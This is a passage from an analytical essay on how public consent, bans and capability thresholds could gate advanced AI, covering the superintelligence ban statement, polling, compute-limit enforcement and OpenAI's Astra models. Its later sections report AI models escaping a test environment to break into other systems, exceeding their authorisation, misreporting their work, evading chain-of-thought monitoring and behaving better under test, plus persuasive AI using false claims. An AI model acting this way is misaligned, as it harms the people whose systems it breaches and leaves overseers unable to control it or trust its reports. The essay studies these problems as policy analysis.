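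A company can apply that rule to products that don't exist yet, but the rule covers only uses that people can foresee. It also assumes that the user is the person who needs protection, whereas a user who wants help with a poison would approve every step. The forum did not oblige the companies to adopt its conclusions. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underlined the importance of what the company was already focusing on, and i.AI had said something similar about Consult.

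A panel could be more useful after specialists have tested a model. Suppose they find that a chatbot gives real help with growing a pathogen, and that its safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100. Whether the chatbot's benefits justify the remaining risk is partly a moral question, and the public has as good a claim to answer it as the company does. The Consult trial gives some reason for optimism, since participants who heard about a technical weakness took it seriously. The organisers would have to show the panel the test results even if the developer objected, and explain the danger without teaching anyone how to exploit it.

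Speed would also be a problem. Nesta prepared the review and the videos, began the Consult sessions in late May, and published the results in July. A company may update a chatbot several times between May and July, and any update could give it new abilities. Under Nesta's rule on significant changes, a panel for such a model would have to meet repeatedly or decide in advance which test results would require it to meet again.

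## A ban on superintelligence until the public agrees

On 22 October 2025, more than 800 scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence (The Nation Thailand, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, 2025). Under their Statement on Superintelligence, the ban would remain until scientists broadly agree that developers will build such systems safely and keep them under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, which also funded Nesta's panels, organised the statement.

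The signatories are unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama; and Prince Harry. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers hoped Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck would appeal to Trump's supporters. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures.

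The ban would apply much earlier than most of the gates described so far, because it would cover development. A company would break it by building a superintelligent system for its own use, even if it never sold access. The ban would also apply before thieves could steal the model or the developer could post its weights online.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This fairly describes the safety condition, but the buy-in condition would keep the ban in place even for a system with excellent safety measures if the public didn't want it.

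### Safe or unsafe, approved or rejected

A superintelligent system could be safe or unsafe, and the public could approve or reject it. The table assumes for now that scientists judge safety correctly.

| | The public approves | The public rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is safe** | The ban may end | Only the buy-in condition keeps the ban |
| **The system is unsafe** | Only the safety condition keeps the ban | Both conditions keep the ban |

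With only the safety condition, scientists could end the ban by agreeing among themselves, whatever everyone else wanted. The public could approve a system that kills people if buy-in were the only condition, perhaps because they like the chatbots they already use. This second mistake is far worse because extinction is irreversible, so the safety condition is the main safeguard against catastrophe.

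The buy-in condition matters most when a system is safe but people reject it, and they might have good reasons. The Statement's preamble mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity as well as extinction. A superintelligence could obey its owner perfectly and still put most people out of work, or give the owner power over everyone else. Scientists have no special authority to decide whether that is acceptable. But under this condition, the public could also refuse a safe system that would have cured diseases.

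Scientists could also wrongly agree that an unsafe system was safe. A sceptical public might in theory still block its release, but most people would have learned about the system's safety from those same scientists, so public approval would be a poor independent check.

The phrase "not lifted before" makes both conditions necessary but not sufficient to end the ban. A government could keep the ban after both are met and still comply with the Statement.

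### What the poll asked

The Future of Life Institute published a poll with the Statement. For the poll, reported in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a survey panel. The firm weighted the sample to match the population and reports a margin of error of 2.2 points.

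Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI", which would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many researchers expect it to follow expert-level AI quickly, possibly within weeks, and that supporters promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes 64 per cent of respondents, its headline figure, as opposed to developing superhuman AI, either permanently or "until it is proven safe and controllable". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* separates the two groups, with 30 per cent choosing never and 34 per cent choosing development only after confirmation that people can control the technology and make it safe.

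Bryson Gillette classed another 16 per cent as ambiguous and 16 per cent as "bought in", meaning that they wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Only 5 per cent chose "as quickly as possible". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed on this basis that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes people who were unsure and the roughly 11 per cent who chose normal business processes.

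Neither of the answers behind the 64 per cent mentions public approval, so the poll supports the safety condition, or an outright ban, but not the buy-in condition. It also gives a rough idea of how a later vote might go. If scientists confirmed that superintelligence was safe and everybody kept to their answer, the 34 per cent would join the 16 per cent already in favour, making 50 per cent, or 66 per cent if the whole ambiguous group joined too. The Statement doesn't specify whether either figure would count as "strong" buy-in.

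Some respondents also supported policies that are hard to reconcile. Seventy-three per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe, so at least 37 per cent supported both. They may have meant only that they wanted more caution.

The sponsor campaigns for a ban, which is a reason to read its summaries carefully but not to dismiss the results. Another campaign's poll gave a similar figure. In a March 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 69 per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until developers met a safety condition.

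### Ways to establish buy-in

A government could repeat the poll every year and lift the ban when support passed some level. This would be cheap, but respondents spend a minute or two on the question and bear no responsibility for the result. Whoever chose the wording would also have a lot of influence, as the September 2026 polls on pausing and slowing AI suggest.

A referendum has clearer authority because every adult citizen can vote and knows that the vote counts. But it reduces the matter to one question, and people may not turn up. Frazier (2026) writes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because turnout was low.

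Legislatures can already pass a ban and repeal it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced his on 8 September. It would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to champion an international ban, according to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation. Representative Yassamin Ansari also called for a ban after Meta's head of AI warned that people could lose control of superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But many people don't trust legislators to speak for the public, which is presumably why the Statement asks for public buy-in and not just a law.

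A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, who hear from experts and discuss a policy over weeks or months. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) describes the best-known recent example, the French climate convention of 2019. Its 150 members had to work out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. They met for seven sessions and produced 149 proposals. The president had promised to pass these on "without a filter", but the resulting 2021 law weakened several of the most important.

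All four methods raise the question of which public has to agree. A superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in California would endanger people in Kenya, who can't vote in American elections. A national vote can show that one country accepts the risk, but not that the others do.

### Three proposals from 2026

Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes to ask the whole world. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist who helps to design citizens' assemblies, and she would prefer a slow process of meetings in person. Because there may not be time, she would start with the chatbots that already reach about a billion people each. Her plan has three tiers:

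1. Chatbots ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models combine the answers into a draft constitution within months, with regional differences left visible.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

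The first tier has some precedent. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. But these users had already chosen Claude, and Landemore accepts that a draft based on an unrepresentative group would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an Economist investigation that found AI models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries used for comparison.

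Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the finished constitution could not be enforced in court, but breaking it would damage a government's or company's reputation. A determined developer could continue even if the constitution clearly stated that nobody should build superintelligence.

Frazier's plan is smaller and has more force. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, chosen by lot for two-year terms, would spend three months learning about AI and then select three constitutions, meaning documents that set out the values and rules a developer trains its model to follow. AI companies, research groups and members of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. CAISI, the US government centre that tested DeepSeek's models, would assess how models trained on each one perform.

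A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Any other company could ignore them. The council would therefore influence how models behave, but it could not ban one. A developer that expected superintelligence to make it enormously rich could easily give up its government sales.

A third approach would limit assemblies to deciding which risks society is willing to accept, and for what benefits. Specialists would determine whether a particular system stays within those limits. Officials would handle emergencies under rules an assembly had helped write, and an assembly would later review whether they had followed them. This division makes sense because a technical investigation may have to finish in hours, needs expert knowledge and can involve details that would help an attacker. It also resembles a capability threshold, where somebody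 makes the moral choice in advance.

The limit is hard to turn into something a specialist can check. An assembly might accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but nobody knows how to measure whether a superintelligence meets that standard. Current estimates of the danger differ from one another by far more than any limit the assembly could set. Specialists might have to report that they can't tell whether the limit is met, so the assembly should also decide what happens in that case.

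The table shows which of these methods could stop a release.

| Method | Who decides | Would the result bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample of people answering alone | No |
| Referendum | A country's voters | Only if a law gives it that effect |
| Legislature | Elected representatives | Yes, within its own territory |
| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot | Only if a government adopts its limits as law |
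| Landemore's global consultation | Chatbot users, then assemblies | No |
| Frazier's council | 100 people chosen by lot | Only as a condition of federal contracts |

### AI systems that persuade the public

A company that needs public approval has a reason to campaign for it, and chatbots are very effective campaign tools. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls people there saying that they had to "sell the public on AGI" or the public would not let them build it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work.) The blogger thezvi quotes him in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

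*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

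The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In the first two experiments combined, 48 per cent of people who had initially opposed the position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

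The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

Whether people felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. These results are the most worrying for a consent test because a company could win approval with a chatbot that exaggerates the safety evidence, and voters probably wouldn't notice.

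But these effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The experiments also used paid volunteers, and a campaign would struggle to get most voters to sit through a 14-minute argument. If 64 per cent of the public opposed superintelligence, a tenth of them had one such conversation, and 48 per cent of those switched, support would rise by about three points. That could decide a close referendum but wouldn't overturn a large majority. Many people talk to chatbots every day, though, and nobody has tested how months of friendly conversation would affect their views.

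A consent rule could allow for this by requiring two votes, perhaps a year apart, so that the effect of a single campaign has time to wear off. It could also bar developers from using their own chatbots to campaign. Labelling messages as AI-generated is unlikely to be enough, since research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that it did not make them less persuasive. Landemore's first tier looks risky because the companies with the most to gain would supply the systems that put the questions and summarise the answers.

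The safety condition is vulnerable too, because scientists can also be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with bad aims could influence the people auditing it.

### What enforcement would involve

The Statement does not include an enforcement plan. In 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a detailed one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks a halt is the only acceptable response to the risk of AI taking over.

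Their plan relies on computing power because nobody can test the abilities of a system that doesn't exist yet. Training a model takes a huge number of calculations, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The United States and China would lead a coalition with the following rules:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
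- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Anyone who has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- Some research into better training methods is illegal, because such methods would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the limits.

Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would have access to the facilities. Inspectors would need to be there in person until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring for the chips.

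These limits would affect much more than superintelligence. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale. This is a problem for supporters who present the ban as narrow. thezvi, for example, argues that if superintelligence is still years away, as critics of the Statement believe, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in the meantime. Scher and colleagues choose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

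The plan's proponents acknowledge that it would give up useful AI abilities and America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an article in Persuasion, adds that an AI that could design a deadly virus might also produce a universal vaccine, so a ban could block the tools people need to survive other disasters.

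An Executive Council, with the US and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. This would put the safety condition into practice, but such a treaty would need another rule to give the public a say.

### Objections and replies

Critics complain that the Statement doesn't define its terms. Hardin's announcement describes superintelligence as beating all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, whereas the preamble requires "essentially all", and a system could easily fall between the two. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, argues that any concrete version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign. Tegmark replies that campaigners rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a good defence of a petition, but a law would still need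 the definitions, and Ball is right that child labour is far easier to regulate than superintelligence.

The Statement also doesn't specify who would decide whether there was a broad scientific consensus, or whether scientists who work for AI companies should count towards it. Bryson Gillette's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. A legislature could appoint such a body, but the choice of members might well determine whether the body found a consensus.

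Rivals who ignore the ban are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, accepts that an American law would also require international agreements and deterrence. Ball worries that a worldwide ban would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Scher and colleagues think their plan carries less authoritarian risk than the current race, but neither side can show how such an organisation would behave after twenty years.

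A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, has ever met both conditions, and suspected that they amount to a permanent ban. IVF suggests that public opposition can fade, but opposition to IVF faded partly because people saw healthy children. A ban on developing superintelligence would prevent that kind of evidence, so supporters of the technology would have to win people over with arguments and experience of weaker systems. A fixed date for each new vote would at least stop the ban from continuing merely because nobody had asked the public again.

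The safety condition may take longer to meet than the condition of public agreement. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for a treaty on the grounds that no technical means of controlling such systems is in sight. If that remains true, public opinion will not affect how long the ban lasts.

Finally, some people doubt that the public can assess the evidence. Ter-Minassian summarises the French physicist Étienne Klein's argument that scientific truth comes from testing, not from majority agreement. The Statement partly meets this objection, because scientists would judge safety and the public would decide only whether it wants the technology. Ter-Minassian adds that many decisions about AI concern its effects on privacy and work, which people can understand without knowing how to train a model. Expert help also has its own problems, because some members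 of the French convention felt that the experts were steering them.

Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain the opposition in the 2025 poll. Bryson Gillette tested what respondents knew about current AI, and 72 per cent of high scorers opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. But respondents scored points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so the test partly measured how much they had heard about AI's dangers.

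## Which dangers these gates catch and which they miss

A ban on superintelligence would at least apply to the worst dangers, while most of the other gates address lesser ones. The table rates how well the tests used by all seven gates would catch eight hazards, assuming that sellers obey the results regardless of their legal force. This assumption is generous to polls and public panels, whose results are not binding, and to the patent office, because a product can still be sold after its patent is refused.

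| Hazard | Patent morality test | EU list of banned practices | China's content test | App store and company rules | Poll on each product | Public panel | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images without consent | Partly: only if the application avows this use | Catches: the ban names it | Partly: an average score can hide it | Partly: reviewers miss hidden features | Catches: the feature is obvious and unpopular | Partly: the risk list omits deliberate misuse | Misses: today's models do this |
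| Hateful or degrading output | Misses: rarely abhorrent enough | Misses: not on the list | Catches: two tests cover discrimination | Partly: output depends on the prompt | Partly: depends on the examples shown | Partly: covers unfair outcomes, not insults | Misses: today's models do this |
| Surveillance and discrimination | Misses: a lawful use usually exists | Partly: wide exceptions for police | Partly: tests for biased answers only | Misses: not a matter of taste | Partly: people foresee lost privacy, not misuse | Catches: privacy and fairness are on the list | Misses: today's models do this |
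| Emotional dependence | Misses: companionship is a legitimate use | Partly: only harmful manipulation or exploitation | Misses: grades one answer at a time | Partly: it worried OpenAI's advisers | Partly: people reject robot romance, not friendly assistants | Partly: Meta's forums discussed chatbot romance | Misses: today's models do this |
| Biological and chemical assistance | Misses: possible abuse doesn't count | Misses: not on the list | Misses: no required questions | Misses: the answers are polite | Partly: only if experts reveal it | Partly: only if organisers show test results | Misses: needs no superintelligence |
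| Cyberattack | Misses: possible abuse doesn't count | Misses: not on the list | Misses: covers attacks on the model, not by it | Misses: scans apps for malware, not for hacking help | Partly: only if experts reveal it | Partly: people can spot a weak safeguard once told | Misses: needs no superintelligence |
| Deception and loss of control | Misses: needs proof that damage is likely | Partly: covers deceiving users, not escaping control | Misses: grades one answer at a time | Misses: reviewers see a short demonstration | Partly: people fear it but can't tell which model | Misses: relies on the developer's evidence | Partly: leaves weaker systems alone |
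| Job loss and concentration of power | Misses: not abhorrent enough | Misses: not on the list | Misses: no single answer reveals it | Misses: not a matter of taste | Partly: people would protect some jobs | Partly: judges one tool at a time | Partly: voters could refuse superintelligence |

Only four of the 56 entries are full catches, and all four are in the first three rows. The hazards in those rows usually have a victim who can complain or an output that a reviewer can look at. In the bottom four rows, no gate is rated higher than "partly".

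Several entries are debatable. The EU's list gets only a partial mark for surveillance, its main subject, because of the police exceptions and because the separate duties on software that manages employees don't start until December 2027. China's content test gets full marks for hateful output even though a model can pass with bad answers to a tenth of the questions. The superintelligence ban gets a partial mark for loss of control because it would stop the most dangerous system before anyone built it, but weaker systems have already escaped from tests.

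### Harm that no single product causes

Job loss and concentration of power are hard to catch because they build up from thousands of products, most of them useful. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes an extreme version of this problem. It sorts the ways AI might kill nearly everyone into five groups, four in which a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system intends to kill and one in which nobody does.

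Their example of the fifth begins with companies letting language models handle their correspondence, and customers come to prefer this. Cheap robots then do people's laundry and accounts and become their friends. AI advisers give politicians better policies, and the economy improves. Robots eventually win legal rights, do nearly all the paid work and outnumber human voters. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, and most of the remaining people starve.

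The ending is hard to take literally, and so is the timetable, in which humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027. The early steps are more believable, and each would pass all seven gates. An examiner of the correspondence software would find a good product that customers like. Seeing the problem would require examining the whole economy, which is more a job for a legislature or a competition authority than for a release gate.

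### How a dangerous product passes

The polite chatbot gets through because its output looks harmless. Meat can look harmless too, but Fry describes how European safety rules measure its risk by the presence of bacteria such as *Salmonella*, and require farmers and abattoirs to share what they know about risks. An offensiveness test doesn't check for any comparable marker of danger. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a specialist's test of what it can do, with the results passed to whoever runs the gate.

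Dual use is a separate problem because it remains even when everyone knows what the product can do. Someone defending a network often needs a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security hole, to prove that the hole is real. An attacker needs the same program to break in. A gate that can only pass or fail the product must therefore either keep it from defenders or let attackers have it too. European patent law settles such cases in the applicant's favour, since the mere possibility of abuse isn't enough to refuse a patent.

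Some abilities are unknown when the product goes on sale. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that a test shows how a model behaves in the situations that evaluators chose. Customers will use it in other situations, and they may connect it to new tools or find prompts that nobody tried. The problem is worst for the patent office because it often sees an application before the model exists.

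### An expected-harm example

Weighing small probabilities of very large harm takes some arithmetic. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a regulator has the staff to investigate either the image editor or the chatbot, but not both.

- The image editor humiliates 50,000 people a year, and this is practically certain.
- The chatbot has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making the difference in a pandemic that kills 10 million people.

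Multiplying the chatbot's probability by the death toll gives an expected 1,000 deaths a year. The regulator should therefore start with the chatbot if one death is worse than 50 humiliations, as most people would probably say. Even this calculation depends on a moral judgement, because no measurement can show how many humiliations are as bad as a death.

Ten years without a pandemic would be little evidence that the chatbot is safe, because it has about a 99.9 per cent chance of causing none in its first ten years, and a completely safe chatbot has a 100 per cent chance. Meanwhile, the editor produces tens of thousands of victims every year, and some of them will talk to journalists, so a gate that responds to complaints will always deal with the editor first.

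The 1 in 10,000 chance is the weakest number here. If the true chance is 1 in 10 million, the chatbot causes one expected death a year and the editor should probably come first. Experts could easily disagree by that much, so the method can't always rank two products. It does show why treating a small or unknown chance as zero is a mistake. An offensiveness test makes that mistake, and the patent board came close to making it with the weed risk that Greenpeace raised.

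The decision also depends on the chatbot's benefits. Suppose it speeds up medical research enough to save 400 lives a year. With the original 1,000 expected deaths a year, releasing it would still cause a net loss of 600 lives a year, so refusing it would be right. But if a safeguard removed 90 per cent of the risk without slowing the research, expected deaths would fall to 100 a year, and the release would save 300 lives a year on balance. Releasing the chatbot with the safeguard would then be better than refusing it or releasing it without the safeguard.

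### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. According to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release played a main part. A gate at the point of sale would therefore not have examined that model, however good its test.

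Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI paused some of its model development for two weeks that summer. Within a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026).

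Refusing to release a model doesn't necessarily make it safe. In November the news site Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions about the next models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Exame's summary, these models are better at mathematics, science and AI research than anything on sale and harder to control in tests, and some may never reach the public. One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the laboratories, but Anthropic told Axios that this does not eliminate the risk. A strict release gate might encourage companies to keep models internal, since a company that can't sell a model still has good reason to use it for its own research.

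### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Capability thresholds are the main alternative to moral tests for the hazards in the lower half of the table. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

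On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached this level. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved development into isolated environments. It also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown security flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them.

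OpenAI released Astra anyway on 3 September, first to a small group of organisations and then to most paying customers. The version on general sale refuses advanced requests such as writing a working exploit, while a limited group of testers can use the model's full power, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. OpenAI plans to give additional vetted security specialists access with fewer restrictions so that they can check vulnerabilities and analyse malware.

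This is a sensible way to handle dual use, because OpenAI checks the customer as well as the product. It resembles the chatbot with a safeguard in the invented example. But "Critical" meant extra safeguards, not a decision to withhold the model, and Sam Altman had said in August that keeping powerful models to "a chosen few" was not a good strategy. The arrangement depends on how well the model's refusals and the customer vetting work. Anyone who gets around the refusals has a tool that OpenAI considered too dangerous for ordinary customers.

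### GPT-6.1 Astra and what followed

On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model reported its work to users.

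OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, not because its abilities had crossed a threshold. The decision still shows that a test for hazards can catch dangers that a moral test would miss. Most customers would have seen an assistant that worked harder. A reviewer looking for offensive output would have passed the model, and the public very probably would have too.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks later. OpenAI classified it as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. (A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model.)

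Anthropic has gone further in one respect by pausing the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although it has kept updating the Mythos and Fable models it already sells. It has also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research into more capable ones. The training delay is the more interesting step here because it applies before there is a model to release.

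The EU has put a related approach into law. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can require a provider to restrict or recall a model. Because the threshold is based on the amount of training rather than on danger, it can catch a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has discovered yet, but it can also miss a smaller model that turns out to be unusually good at biology.

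### Who sets the level

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. Anthropic also sets its own thresholds, including the weapons thresholds that apply to Claude Opus 5.5, and changed its policy in February 2026. A company that writes its own rules can tighten them as it learns more or relax them when they become expensive.

A developer also decides which dangers count. Help Net Security lists harmful persuasion among the risk areas in OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as tracked categories. A model that could persuade voters of almost anything would cross none of those thresholds. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make this look like a serious gap, particularly for any gate that depends on public consent.

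Outsiders mostly learn what the developer tells them. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, highlights that line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The newsletter accepts that something was probably postponed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The complaint is fair and applies to most voluntary thresholds.

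Finance has dealt with self-assessment for longer than AI has. Fry describes an Australian model with three lines of defence. The managers who run the business identify and control its risks, a separate group of specialists challenges them, and an independent function reports to the board every year on whether everyone followed the rules. A fuller review every three years checks whether the rules work. Anthropic has begun something like this by giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Annual reports would be too slow for companies that release a new model every couple of months.

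### When tests reach their limits

Some of the tests behind these thresholds are no longer informative. The UK's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, as its hardest test of this kind. Vishal Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Because both Astra models succeeded in every completed attempt, the test can't show which of them is more dangerous, or by how much.

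The result also needs some caution, partly because a setup error gave the models more access to the internal network than the institute intended, though they had no passwords. Real attackers would first have to get into the network, and would also have to get past the developer's safeguards and avoid anyone watching the network. The institute plans a harder version that starts some attempts from outside the network.

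Good results can also mislead. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Less than four weeks after publishing that result, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for failing to stay within its authorisation. A clean result for one version is weak evidence about the next. It doesn't even prove that the tested version is safe, because a model that passes all 100 trials could still fail about 3 per cent of the time.

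Models may also behave better when they notice they are being tested. OpenAI itself reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Mowshowitz, who thinks the precautions would probably fail when they mattered most, expects this kind of monitoring to lose its value soon. If he is right, measurements will become less trustworthy as more comes to depend on them.

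Finally, these capability thresholds do not cover humiliation or consent. None of OpenAI's three tracked categories concerns sexual images, and the image editor could cause harm without reaching the threshold in any of them. A developer can address such images in its ordinary usage rules, but that is an ethical exclusion. Better testing will not close this gap, which is the reverse of the pattern in the table. The two kinds of test can also give different results in practice, as DeepSeek's poor results in the American evaluation suggest.

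### Requiring a hazard finding and a public mandate

Each approach misses dangers that the other catches, so several proposals combine them. The Statement on Superintelligence sets both scientific consensus and public buy-in as conditions. OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

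NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) sets out OpenAI's two principles. The first is that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The second is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control. Altman wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter is acceptable, and the company accepts that the laboratories should not settle this alone, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026).

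OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Developers can compute perplexity early and often, but it measures general ability, and a model could predict text very well while refusing every question about pathogens. Perplexity would work better as a trigger for closer testing than as the basis for a final decision. The proposal also makes the ability to monitor a model the main criterion for going past the first threshold, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than its predecessor on some tests of how well it can be monitored.

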